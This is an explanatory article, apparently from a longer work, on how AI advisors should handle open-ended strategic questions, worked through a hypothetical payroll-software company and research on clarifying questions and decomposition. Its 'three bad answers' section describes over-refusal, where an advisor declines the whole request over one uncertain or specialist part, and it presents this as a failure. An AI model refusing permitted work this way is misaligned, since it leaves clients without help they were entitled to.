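# How AI advisors should answer open-ended strategic questions beyond their competence

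## What puts a strategic question beyond an advisor's competence

An open-ended strategic question asks for a course of action towards a broad goal, with no agreed test of a right answer. People have long put such questions to consultants, lawyers and well-placed friends, and now also put them to AI assistants. Most of these assistants run on a large language model ("model" for short), an AI system trained on text to produce text. An advisor, whether a person or an AI assistant, can seldom answer such a question outright, but can still do a good deal for the client, the person or organization that asks for the advice and will act on it. The advisor can find out what the client wants, break the goal into parts, estimate the uncertain ones, recommend a course of action, and state the limits of the advisor's own knowledge.

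A hypothetical company sells payroll software to restaurants in a country with 40,000 of them. It has 2,400 customers, or 6% of the market. Each month it gains 60 customers and loses 2% of its existing ones, currently 48, so it grows by about 12. The market leader has 12,000 customers, or 30%. The company's managers type "Tell us how to win the market" into an AI assistant.

### Hard questions and ill-structured ones

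Difficulty alone does not put a question beyond an advisor's competence. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof.

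An answer to one of the hardest questions in mathematics took about a day to check. Nobody can check a plan to win the payroll market that way. The company could follow a plan for five years, end up with 9,000 customers, and still not know whether a different plan would have done better.

The classic account of this difference comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. A problem is well structured, on his account, to the extent that it meets these conditions:

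1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting position, the goal, and every position in between.
3. The solver can represent the possible moves from each position to the next.
4. The solver can represent whatever knowledge it may pick up about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
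6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

Proving a theorem in formal logic comes close to meeting these conditions, since a proof checker can test the answer and there is no outside world to predict. "Win the market" meets almost none of them. The managers have not said what would count as winning. Nobody can list all the possible moves, which include cutting the price, buying a rival, bundling the software with card terminals, and things no one in the industry has thought of yet. Nobody can accurately predict how 40,000 restaurant owners would respond to any of them.

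Simon argued that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that most problems start out ill structured and gain structure as someone works on them. His aim was nearly the opposite of showing that ill-structured problems are beyond machines. An architect designing a house soon has to design a heating system, and that part of the problem is well structured because it has a required indoor temperature and a known coldest day. Similarly, part of the payroll company's question is how many customers it will have in a year if both monthly rates hold. The answer is about 2,530, which anyone can check with a spreadsheet. Simon saw that working this way has a weakness, because the parts interact and a solution to one can upset another.

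In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) call strategic decisions an archetype of the ill-structured problem. They contrast these decisions with chess and protein folding, where the objective is fixed and people can check a solution against an independent truth. They add that managers must act on a judgment long before they can learn whether it was right. Simon, however, thought that only a single chess move was fairly well structured, and that a whole game was ill structured because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

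### Risk and uncertainty

Because of that delay, the answer depends on the future. Discussions of this usually start with the American economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) gave separate meanings to "risk" and "uncertainty", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records. With uncertainty, they don't know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group.

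Knight gives the example of a champagne producer who cannot tell which bottles will burst, but who can treat the loss as a fixed cost because a nearly constant share of them do. Insurers do the same with fires. Knight's manufacturer, who is considering enlarging the factory, cannot do this because there are too few similar cases to count.

The payroll company faces both. Its monthly loss of customers is like the bottles. Nobody can say which restaurants will leave next month, but about 48 will, and if they leave independently of one another, the number will fall between 35 and 61 in about 19 months out of 20. The true range is wider, because restaurants differ and a recession would close many of them at once. Knight made a similar reservation about insurance and saw "all gradations" between the two extremes. Whether the market leader would respond to a price cut with one of its own is a question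 like the manufacturer's.

Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, argue that Knightian uncertainty limits what AI can predict for entrepreneurs. They divide this uncertainty into four linked problems: the actors' ignorance, practical indeterminism, the novelty that other people introduce, and "competitive recursion", in which rivals react to one another. Competitive recursion applies here because the leader's price depends partly on what the leader expects the company to do. The company will use the advice to decide what to do, and the leader may be asking the same assistant.

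Economists have argued about Knight's distinction ever since. The main objection comes from Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and L. J. Savage, who tied probability to betting. Someone who will accept a bet on an event at odds of two to one, but no worse, is treating its probability as one third, whether or not anyone has statistics on it. If a person's bets obey certain rules of consistency, an observer can work out a probability for every event the person might bet on, so Knight's uncertainty becomes risk.

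Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied with a thought experiment. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and another holds exactly 50 of each. Most of the people he informally asked preferred to bet on the 50–50 urn, whether the winning color was red or black. Let *p* be the probability they give to red from the unknown urn. The preference on red implies *p* < 0.5. The preference on black implies 1 − *p* < 0.5, so *p* > 0.5. No value of *p* fits both, so these people, many of them otherwise reasonable, are not acting on a probability.

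In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay (2020), who wrote a book of the same name with Mervyn King, argues that rational people do not bet on most things, that the sensible response to uncertainty is generally "I don't know", and that making up numbers does not help. He prefers a plan that holds up when events go badly to one that is optimal under invented odds.

Kay's argument is persuasive for horse races, which anyone can ignore. The payroll company cannot stand aside, because leaving its price alone is also a bet on what the leader will do. Knight observed that in a single case people express their estimate as a probability and act on it much as they would on a known risk. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024) argue in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* that Knight nevertheless thought the future was really open and rejected probability theory as the basis for dealing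 with it. An advisor can respect that view and still be useful by giving a probability and saying that it rests on judgment, not on a count of past cases. Kay's preference for sturdy plans makes sense with or without such probabilities, which help only if the advisor is somewhat calibrated, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

### Four gaps

"Beyond the advisor's competence" can therefore mean several things, and they call for different responses. In the payroll company's request there are four.

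The client has some of the facts the advisor lacks. The managers did not say how much money they can spend, what they earn from a customer, or why restaurants leave. Better software would not have kept restaurants that went out of business, but it might have kept those that left because the software paid their cooks late. The advisor cannot work out the cause from the 2% figure alone, but the managers may have the cancellation emails on file. When missing facts like these would change the advice, the advisor should ask the client a clarifying question. Some questions are not worth the client's time, though, and asking does not settle everything. In Simon's example, an architect hears about the family, the rooms and the budget (which the architect assumes is really 1.5 or 2 times the stated figure), and the goals of the design are still quite incomplete.

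Other things are unknown to everyone, so asking the client more questions will not help. For example, the market leader's own managers may not have decided how to respond to a price cut. The advisor should give a probability and the reason for it. One reason to think the leader is unlikely to match the cut is that it would give up revenue on 12,000 customers to hold off a rival with 2,400.

A question can also be beyond an advisor because it needs judgment that someone else has. If a company is thinking of buying a smaller competitor, a local competition lawyer could probably say whether the regulator would object, while an assistant may know the statute but have little idea how officials apply it. Knight noted that the same person's foresight varies from one kind of problem to another, so being good at reading people, for instance, doesn't guarantee being good at anything else. Organizations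 have long worked around this by consulting specialists. Simon quotes a 1923 account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The head of construction knew enough about gunnery, torpedoes and signalling to draft a plausible scheme, then called in the specialists part by part, until some fourteen departments had helped settle the final details. An advisor can do the same on a small scale if it knows where its judgment is weak, by flagging that part of the question and referring the client to someone better placed to answer it.

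This gap in expertise depends on who is advising. As models improve at competition law, they will need to refer fewer questions about it to specialists, but that improvement alone won't give them knowledge of what is in the company's cancellation emails.

The remaining choice is one of values, and it belongs to the client. Winning might mean having more customers than the leader, making the most profit, or selling the firm to the leader at a good price. These goals conflict, since a price cut that brings in restaurants can wipe out the profit on them. Research and specialists also can't settle how much of their own money the owners should stake. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, made the general case about social policy, whose problems they called "wicked". They argued that nobody can describe these problems definitively, and that there is no objective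 definition of fairness where people hold different values. They thought the search for a scientific basis for solving them was bound to fail, a much more pessimistic view than Simon's. A company is an easier case than a society because its owners have the authority to choose, although founders and investors often want different things. Once they have chosen, much of the rest of the problem takes on the structure Simon described. Until then, the advisor should return the choice to them and explain what they would give up with each option.

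Missing facts and undecided values are easy to confuse because the advisor uncovers both by asking the same question, "What do you mean by winning?" If the managers have a target in mind, they will name it. If they haven't agreed on one, they still need to choose, and the advisor should not choose for them by guessing.

### Three bad answers

A confident plan is the most tempting bad answer because it looks like what the client asked for. An advisor might tell the company to cut its price by a fifth, hire ten salespeople and overtake the leader in three years. This advice ignores the unknowable future: the plan works if the leader doesn't respond, and the advisor hasn't warned the client that it may. The advisor has also made a choice of values without saying so, by measuring winning by the number of customers.

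The list of generic options, such as improving the product, reviewing pricing, investing in marketing and exploring partnerships, makes the opposite mistake. Every item is defensible, but the same list would suit a firm that sells booking software to dentists. That is a sign that the advisor has ignored the missing facts, because it has learned nothing about this company that would rule out any item. The list also leaves too much to the owners, who should choose their goal but came for help ranking the ways to reach it.

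An advisor that refuses usually says either that nobody can predict markets or that the company should consult a professional. Each is true of part of the question, since the leader's reaction is hard to predict and buying a competitor does require a lawyer. The advisor's mistake is to treat one gap as a reason to decline the whole request. It then ignores the missing facts, which it could have begun to gather by asking a single question. Declining to help when a useful answer is possible is called over-refusal. Here the advisor could have given a useful answer from the managers' own figures. The company loses 48 customers for every 60 it gains, so it should find out why customers leave before it spends anything on winning new ones.

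## Finding out what the client wants

An advisor could ask the payroll company's managers dozens of questions, such as what they mean by winning, how much they can spend, why restaurants leave, how many salespeople they have, and whether the owners hope to sell. Answering them all could take the managers days, and many of the answers would not change the advice. But the advisor has to assume an answer to any question it skips, and the assumption may be wrong. One way to choose between asking and assuming, from decision theory, is to estimate how much the answer would improve the decision.

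### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected result of choosing after hearing the answer to a question, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI assistants and traces it to work in the 1960s by Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard.

Suppose the advisor is weighing two plans. Plan A cuts the price to take restaurants from the market leader. Plan B keeps the price the same and sells extra services to existing customers. The advisor thinks "win" means market share with probability 0.4 and profit with probability 0.6, and scores each plan on how well it would serve each goal.

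| | Managers want share (0.4) | Managers want profit (0.6) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Plan B | 3 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Better plan for each goal | 10 | 9 | 9.4 |

If the advisor doesn't ask, it should recommend plan B, which has an expected result of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6. If it asks first, it will recommend plan A to managers who want share and plan B to managers who want profit, for an expected result of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4. The question is worth 9.4 − 6.6 = 2.8, less the trouble of answering it.

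In symbols, the value of a question is

Σ p(*y*) × max E[*U*(*a*) | *y*] − max E[*U*(*a*)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*, each maximum is over the available plans *a*, and *U*(*a*) is how well a plan serves the client.

All of the 2.8 comes from the case where the managers say "share". The advisor then switches from plan B to plan A, and the result rises from 3 to 10, a gain of 7 with a probability of 0.4. If they say "profit", the advisor recommends plan B, as it would have done without asking. An advisor that was already 95% sure the managers wanted profit would gain only 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 by asking, and might reasonably skip the question.

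The calculation also assumes that the managers know what they want. If their answer matches their real goal only 80% of the time, the expected result after asking drops to 8.0, and the question is worth 1.4, half as much as before.

According to Dong and colleagues, an assistant should decide whether to ask a question based on how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a wrong action would do, and how much effort the question would require. Many existing systems consider only the ambiguity, and ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. They apply the same threshold whether the doubt is about the color of a chart or about whether to sell the company.

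They turned the formula into a procedure for two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then predicts the answers to several candidate questions, works out how each answer would change its choice, and asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking. When no question's value exceeds the penalty, the model acts. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

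Those tasks had known scores, and the researchers decided in advance how much to penalize each question. The payroll company's advisor would have to make up both numbers. It can still use the formula to rank its questions, because it doesn't need exact scores to see that asking about the managers' goal matters more than asking about the size of their sales team.

### Questions worth nothing

A client's answer can be informative without helping the advisor decide what to recommend. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would tell the assistant something about the traveler but wouldn't help it choose a flight. It should ask whether the traveler has to arrive by a certain time.

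Even asking "What do you mean by winning?" may not improve the advice. Suppose the advisor thinks of plan C, finding out why restaurants leave and fixing the cause. If the company cut its monthly loss from 2% to 1%, it would lose 24 customers a month instead of 48, and its growth would triple from 12 a month to 36. That would help both share and profit. If plan C scores 10 for share and 9 for profit, and neither of the other plans beats it on either goal, the expected result is 9.4 whether or not the advisor asks. The advisor can therefore recommend plan C and leave the question until the managers decide what to do with the extra revenue, when the answer will matter again.

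An advisor can test whether a question is worth asking without using any numbers. Before asking, it can write down the plausible answers and the recommendation it would make after each. If the recommendations are all the same, it should drop the question.

### How often models ask

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured how often models ask questions when a request is incomplete. To build their test, VagueBench, they took 4,930 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant and removed information from each, so they knew exactly what was missing. In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and preferably with a private room, but the model sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". Another model plays the user and reveals a missing detail only when asked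 about it.

On the vaguest requests, the seven models the researchers tested asked a question between 1.2% and 10.8% of the time, with GPT-5.4 asking most often. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that the researchers later trained, asked 2.0% of the time. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Two graduate students judged 50 of the same requests, and both thought every one called for a question. On 50 requests with the goal removed but the details kept, one student chose to ask 96% of the time and the other 98%.

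The comparison is unfair to the models, because the students saw the complete request next to the vague one and so knew what was missing. A person who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might sensibly list five restaurants at different prices. VagueBench also counts asking a question as correct for every vague request, whether or not the answer would help. A perfect advisor might therefore score well below 100%, though probably not as low as 2%.

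Models may answer ambiguous questions directly because they do not notice the ambiguity, or because they notice it and answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most of the models recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than about 5% when they simply had to answer.

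Most of these models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition was worse than the 60–80% suggests. Su and Cardie think the gap comes from training that rewards responses people rate as helpful, which usually means direct answers, but they didn't test this. Models asked for clarification even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages, although the passages couldn't show which Annie the person meant. An advisor that has read ten articles about the payroll market might likewise ask less, even though it still doesn't know what the managers want. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, were already old when the study appeared in May 2026.

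Models ask questions much more often in some other settings. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) studied agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. It removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete ones, and gave each agent a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81–97% of its attempts, depending on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 12–63%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0–50%.

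AI agents often completed more tasks when they could ask the user for missing information. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% when it could not ask and 78% when it could, counting a task as complete if one of three attempts succeeded. It had completed all of the tasks in their original form. GPT-5.2 gained slightly more in total, but less than half as much per question as the other models. On a set of 100 programming repairs, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% by asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts and completed 79% whether or not it could ask. The agents could reliably infer the missing information in 35 of the repairs, so asking about it would only have interrupted the user.

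The wording of the instructions also affected how many questions the model asked. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was in a live session and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they said the user was a busy executive, it asked 124. Questions improved its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points in the live session and by 16.7 with the executive. Clients can therefore influence how many questions an assistant asks by saying how much time they have.

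The rate of asking was 2% in one study and 97% in another, which suggests that it depends heavily on the setting. The managers' message in a chat window is closer to VagueBench, where models had no special tool for asking and could finish the job with a single reply. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what an assistant does today.

### Training models to ask

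The easiest remedy is to tell a model to ask more questions, but it then asks them indiscriminately. When Zhang and colleagues added such an instruction to Qwen3.5-27B, it asked questions on 47.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%, but also on 42.8% of requests that were already complete. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) similarly reports that models given instructions either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

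Training the model to ask clarifying questions works better. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the same model for questions that recovered missing details and led to better answers. After this training, it asked questions on 91.2% of the vaguest requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones. However, the simulated user always cooperated, while real clients change their minds or give incomplete answers.

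A reward for recovering information can still encourage questions like the one about the airline. Huang and colleagues designed CLEAT to reward better decisions instead. It continues a partly finished conversation in two ways. In one, the model asks a particular question, receives the answer and finishes the task. In the other, it carries on as it normally would. The simulated user has the same hidden goal in both. After several runs of each, the value of the question is the average score with it minus the average score without it.

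The researchers use these differences to train a small "controller" to predict how much each possible question would add, and to train the model itself to ask useful questions and act on the answers. They keep repeating the comparison during training because the value of a question changes as the model improves. The model gains more from asking as it gets better at using answers, and less as it gets better at working without them. It can even do worse after asking if it misuses the answer. The standard formula leaves this out because it assumes that the advisor always makes the best choice.

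Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method and 26.7% for the untrained model. In some other settings, its lead was less than a point. A separate comparison across six settings found that choosing which questions to try by their predicted value worked better than choosing them by how much they would reveal.

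CLEAT would be hard to apply directly to strategic advice. It has to replay the same conversation many times, which no real client would sit through, and it needs a score for the final result. Strategic plans have no agreed score, so a model would have to learn on tasks that do, such as travel planning, and then apply what it learned to strategy.

### A simulated consulting interview

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the payroll company's request. One of its tasks uses 423 cases from the casebooks and club materials with which business students prepare for consulting interviews. The tested model starts with only the client's problem. Another model plays the interviewer and reveals the remaining facts, such as costs, market size or competitors' behavior, only when the tested model asks about the relevant topic. The interview lasts up to 12 rounds and should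 end with a recommendation.

An AI judge then reads the transcript alongside the full case and its reference solution. It gives marks out of 10 for structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication, and the overall score is their average. Under the judge's instructions, a 7 is above average with fixable weaknesses, and an 8 is the level of a working consultant.

Average scores ran from about 6.3 to 8.3 and depended more on how the researchers set up each model than on which model they used. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, all four models scored between 7.06 and 7.20. The top score, 8.28, came from a method that rewrites a model's instructions after reviewing its earlier attempts. Having a model criticize and revise its own answers lowered scores. Quantitative reasoning was usually the weakest of the four skills.

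The judge always came from a different model family than the model it was marking. To check the judge, three people independently marked 500 transcripts. The correlation between the judge's overall scores and their average was 0.89, and 85% of the judge's scores were within one point of that average. In a smaller check on 20 cases, people gave lower marks than the judge, especially for quantitative reasoning and communication. One point separates "above average" from "consultant", so the judge is more useful for ranking methods than for showing whether a model has reached a consultant's level.

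The scores are also weak evidence of whether a model would ask questions without encouragement. The interviewer opens by telling the candidate to clarify the objective and outline an approach, and it offers hints if the candidate gets stuck. The payroll company's managers would do neither. The judge also doesn't mark the questions separately, so a model could make up for weak questions with a polished recommendation.

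The main results come from DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, both old by the time the study appeared in September 2026. The researchers also tested two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which did no better overall. Newer models may not have improved at this kind of interview, or GPT-4.1, which judged both of them, may have failed to detect the improvement.

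### Answering under stated assumptions

One objection to asking so many questions is that it shifts work to the client. The managers wanted a plan, and instead they get a list of questions to answer. Pu and colleagues note that questions interrupt people, delay the work, and can erode trust if asked too often.

Better questions can reduce the burden. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 76 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an assistant, which asked questions until they chose to stop. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with a specially trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained version. With the trained assistant, they also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534 and got closer to the target. However, its questions were each about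 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more in total. They could also see the picture the whole time, whereas the managers may not have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

Asking questions can also make people less likely to catch mistakes in the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, and had an assistant ask half of them two questions before it answered. Two of every three answers broke a requirement in the person's instructions. People who had been asked questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to miss an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. A manager who has just explained the company's goals to an AI advisor may likewise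 assume the plan fits them.

An advisor can avoid much of this burden by giving a provisional answer straight away, stating what it assumed, and asking only the one or two questions that could overturn the answer. For the payroll company, it might write:

> I've assumed that you care more about profit than market share, and that most of the restaurants you lose are still in business. If so, I'd leave your price alone for now and find out why they cancel, starting with the last 100 cancellations. If you would give up profit to gain share, a price cut is worth testing. If most of those restaurants have closed, better software won't keep them, and I'd put the money into sales.

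The managers can use this answer at once if its assumptions are right, and correct it in a sentence if they are wrong. In the earlier example, an advisor that recommended plan B and said it was assuming profit would do as well as one that asked first, provided that managers who wanted share always spoke up. If only half of them did, the expected result would be 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3) = 8.0. That is better than the 6.6 from a silent guess, but only half the gain from asking first. The advisor should therefore put its assumptions at the top, where a busy reader will see them.

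When the missing information is a choice of values, the advisor should also say what it would recommend under the other choice, as the sample answer does for share, so that the managers still make the decision. This works for one or two open points, but five yes-or-no questions would produce 32 combinations, so the advisor has to pick the few that matter most.

A provisional answer is safe only if the client can correct it before anyone acts on it. If the managers have authorized an AI agent to change prices and email all 2,400 customers, it should ask what they mean by winning before it does either.

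## Breaking a goal into parts that can be checked

Suppose the managers reply that winning means having more customers than the market leader. The advisor still can't say how to do that, but it can split the question into smaller ones whose answers together settle it. This is called decomposition, and it helps because the company already has the answers to some of the smaller questions.

### Building an issue tree

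The advisor starts by restating the goal as a quantity and a date. If the market leader stays at its present size, "win the market" might become "have more than 12,000 customers in 36 months". Without a date, nobody could tell a plan that works in three years from one that takes thirty.

Next, the advisor writes down what determines the quantity. The number of customers in 36 months is the number today, plus those that join, minus those that leave. The advisor can then split the restaurants that leave into those that close, those that move to another product, and those that stop using payroll software. Consultants draw these splits as a branching diagram called an issue tree.

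The usual rule for drawing a tree of questions comes from Barbara Minto, who developed it at the consulting firm McKinsey in the late 1960s. The branches under each question should be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", meaning they don't overlap or leave gaps. Sorting lost customers into "left because of the price" and "moved to the market leader" fails on both counts. The advisor would count a restaurant twice if it moved to the leader to save money, and would miss one that closed.

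The advisor keeps splitting until each part is a known fact, something the company can measure, a forecast, or a choice.

| Part | Kind | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers today (2,400) | Known fact | Company records |
| New customers a month (60) | Known fact | Company records |
| Share of lost customers that closed down | Measurable | Look up the last 100 cancellations |
| Share of restaurants that sign up after a sales visit | Measurable | Count visits and sign-ups for a few months |
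| Whether the leader would match a price cut | Forecast | Estimate a probability |
| How much profit to give up for growth | Choice | Ask the owners |

Splitting a goal further is worthwhile only if it could change the advice. Dividing the 60 new customers by city, for example, would help only if the company might sell differently in different cities.

### Where the company is heading

Some of the known facts are enough for a useful calculation. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of customers after *t* months, *a* the number that join each month, and *c* the share that leave each month. Then

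*N*(*t* + 1) = *N*(*t*) + *a* − *c* × *N*(*t*)

The company loses a fixed share of its customers, so it loses more of them as it grows. Growth stops when losses equal additions, which happens at *N* = *a*/*c*. For this company, that is 60/0.02 = 3,000 customers, or 7.5% of the market.

Subtracting *a*/*c* from both sides of the equation shows that the gap between the company and its ceiling shrinks by the fraction *c* every month. The path is therefore

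*N*(*t*) = *a*/*c* + (*N*(0) − *a*/*c*) × (1 − *c*)^*t*

The company is now 600 customers below its ceiling. After 36 months, about 48% of that gap (0.98^36) will remain, leaving the company with about 2,710 customers. The advisor can change either rate and repeat the calculation.

| | New customers a month | Monthly loss | Ceiling | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 2% | 3,000 | 2,710 |
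| Twice the additions | 120 | 2% | 6,000 | 4,260 |
| Half the loss rate | 60 | 1% | 6,000 | 3,490 |
| Four times the additions | 240 | 2% | 12,000 | 7,360 |
| A quarter of the loss rate | 60 | 0.5% | 12,000 | 3,990 |
| No losses | 60 | 0% | None | 4,560 |

The company could raise its ceiling to 12,000 customers, the leader's present size, by either winning 240 customers a month or cutting its loss rate to 0.5%. Getting halfway from its current size to that ceiling would take about 34 months with more additions, but more than 11 years with the lower loss rate.

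Before anyone makes a forecast, the managers can see from this table that the company will never catch the leader if nothing changes. Keeping more customers won't be enough by itself either. Even if no restaurant ever left again, the company would need 160 months, or more than 13 years, to reach 12,000 at 60 new customers a month. Finding out why customers leave is still a sensible first step, but managers who want to overtake the leader in three years need a different plan, a later date or another goal.

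The advisor can also work backwards from the goal. To reach 12,000 customers in 36 months at the present loss rate, the company would have to win about 420 a month, seven times as many as now. That comes to about 15,000 restaurants over three years, more than a third of those in the country. The managers know their market well enough to judge whether that is realistic.

This assumes that additions, the loss rate and the leader's size stay constant, and that rivals don't react. It also ignores the shrinking pool of restaurants left to win. Some of these assumptions could be too pessimistic. If customers recommend the software to other restaurants, additions will rise as the company grows. Suppose 30 of the 60 monthly additions come from recommendations, and that this number grows in proportion to the customer base. The ceiling is then 4,000 instead of 3,000. The company can check this by asking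 new customers how they heard about the software.

### Testing which part matters most

A sensitivity test changes one part at a time to see how much the result changes. Raising additions by 10% would give the payroll company 155 more customers after 36 months, and cutting the loss rate by 10% would give it 138 more. The two effects are similar in size, but one part may be much easier to change than the other.

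A better test varies each part across its plausible range. Suppose the managers think additions could be anywhere from 50 to 90 a month, and the loss rate anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%. Varying additions gives a 36-month result between about 2,450 and 3,490, while varying the loss rate gives one between 2,400 and 3,070. The advisor should then spend more effort on additions, narrowing the estimate and looking for ways to increase them.

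Changing one part at a time can mislead when the parts depend on each other, a weakness Simon also saw in splitting up ill-structured problems. A price cut might double additions to 120 a month but attract restaurants that leave as soon as they find something cheaper. If that raised the loss rate to 3%, the ceiling would be 4,000 customers instead of 6,000, and the company would have about 3,470 after 36 months instead of 4,260. The advisor should therefore test each plan by changing every part it would affect together.

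### Whether decomposition improves estimates

In an early study, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to estimate quantities either directly or by breaking them into parts. Those who used parts were more accurate, especially on subjects they knew little about.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found a narrower benefit. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities directly or to estimate several components, which were then multiplied together. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate ten times too high or too low scores 10.

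| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
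| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six large quantities. People have little feel for numbers of that size. About three quarters of those who guessed the number of car accidents directly put it below 1.5 million, but the true figure was 24.1 million. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold, but they got that by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold, and the gains for shoes and pants were small enough to be due to chance.

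Decomposition made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities, although the difference was statistically clear only for Argentine immigrants. People disagreed about each part of the immigrant question as widely as about the total, so splitting it replaced one poor guess with several and multiplied their errors together. The median estimate of one part, the population of the United States, was wrong by a factor of nearly two, though in practice anyone could have looked that number up.

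MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition works best when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't all push the result the same way. Multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a result that is 44% too high. At the payroll company, an optimistic sales manager might put additions at 72 a month instead of 60 and the loss rate at 1.6% instead of 2%. The ceiling would then be 4,500, or 50% too high. Multiplying a chain of probabilities can compound errors in the same way.

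Breaking the problem into parts also didn't make people's estimates precise. Only 9.0% of their estimates fell within 10% of the true value, compared with 10.9% of direct estimates. Both groups were overconfident, expecting 32.6% and 38.9% of their estimates, respectively, to be that close.

These experiments are only a partial guide to strategic advice, because people had to guess every part from memory, while the payroll company can look up its additions and losses. Without a tree, the managers might still guess next year's customer numbers quite well, but they would be less likely to realize that the company is heading for a ceiling of 3,000 customers, or to see what would raise it. MacGregor and Armstrong measured the accuracy of estimates, not whether decomposition helps people notice such a ceiling or ways to raise it. Trials that taught founders to test their business theories come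 closer to measuring that.

### Missing branches

People can fail to notice that a branch is missing from a tree. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe one of their experiments, in which people studied a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that won't start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

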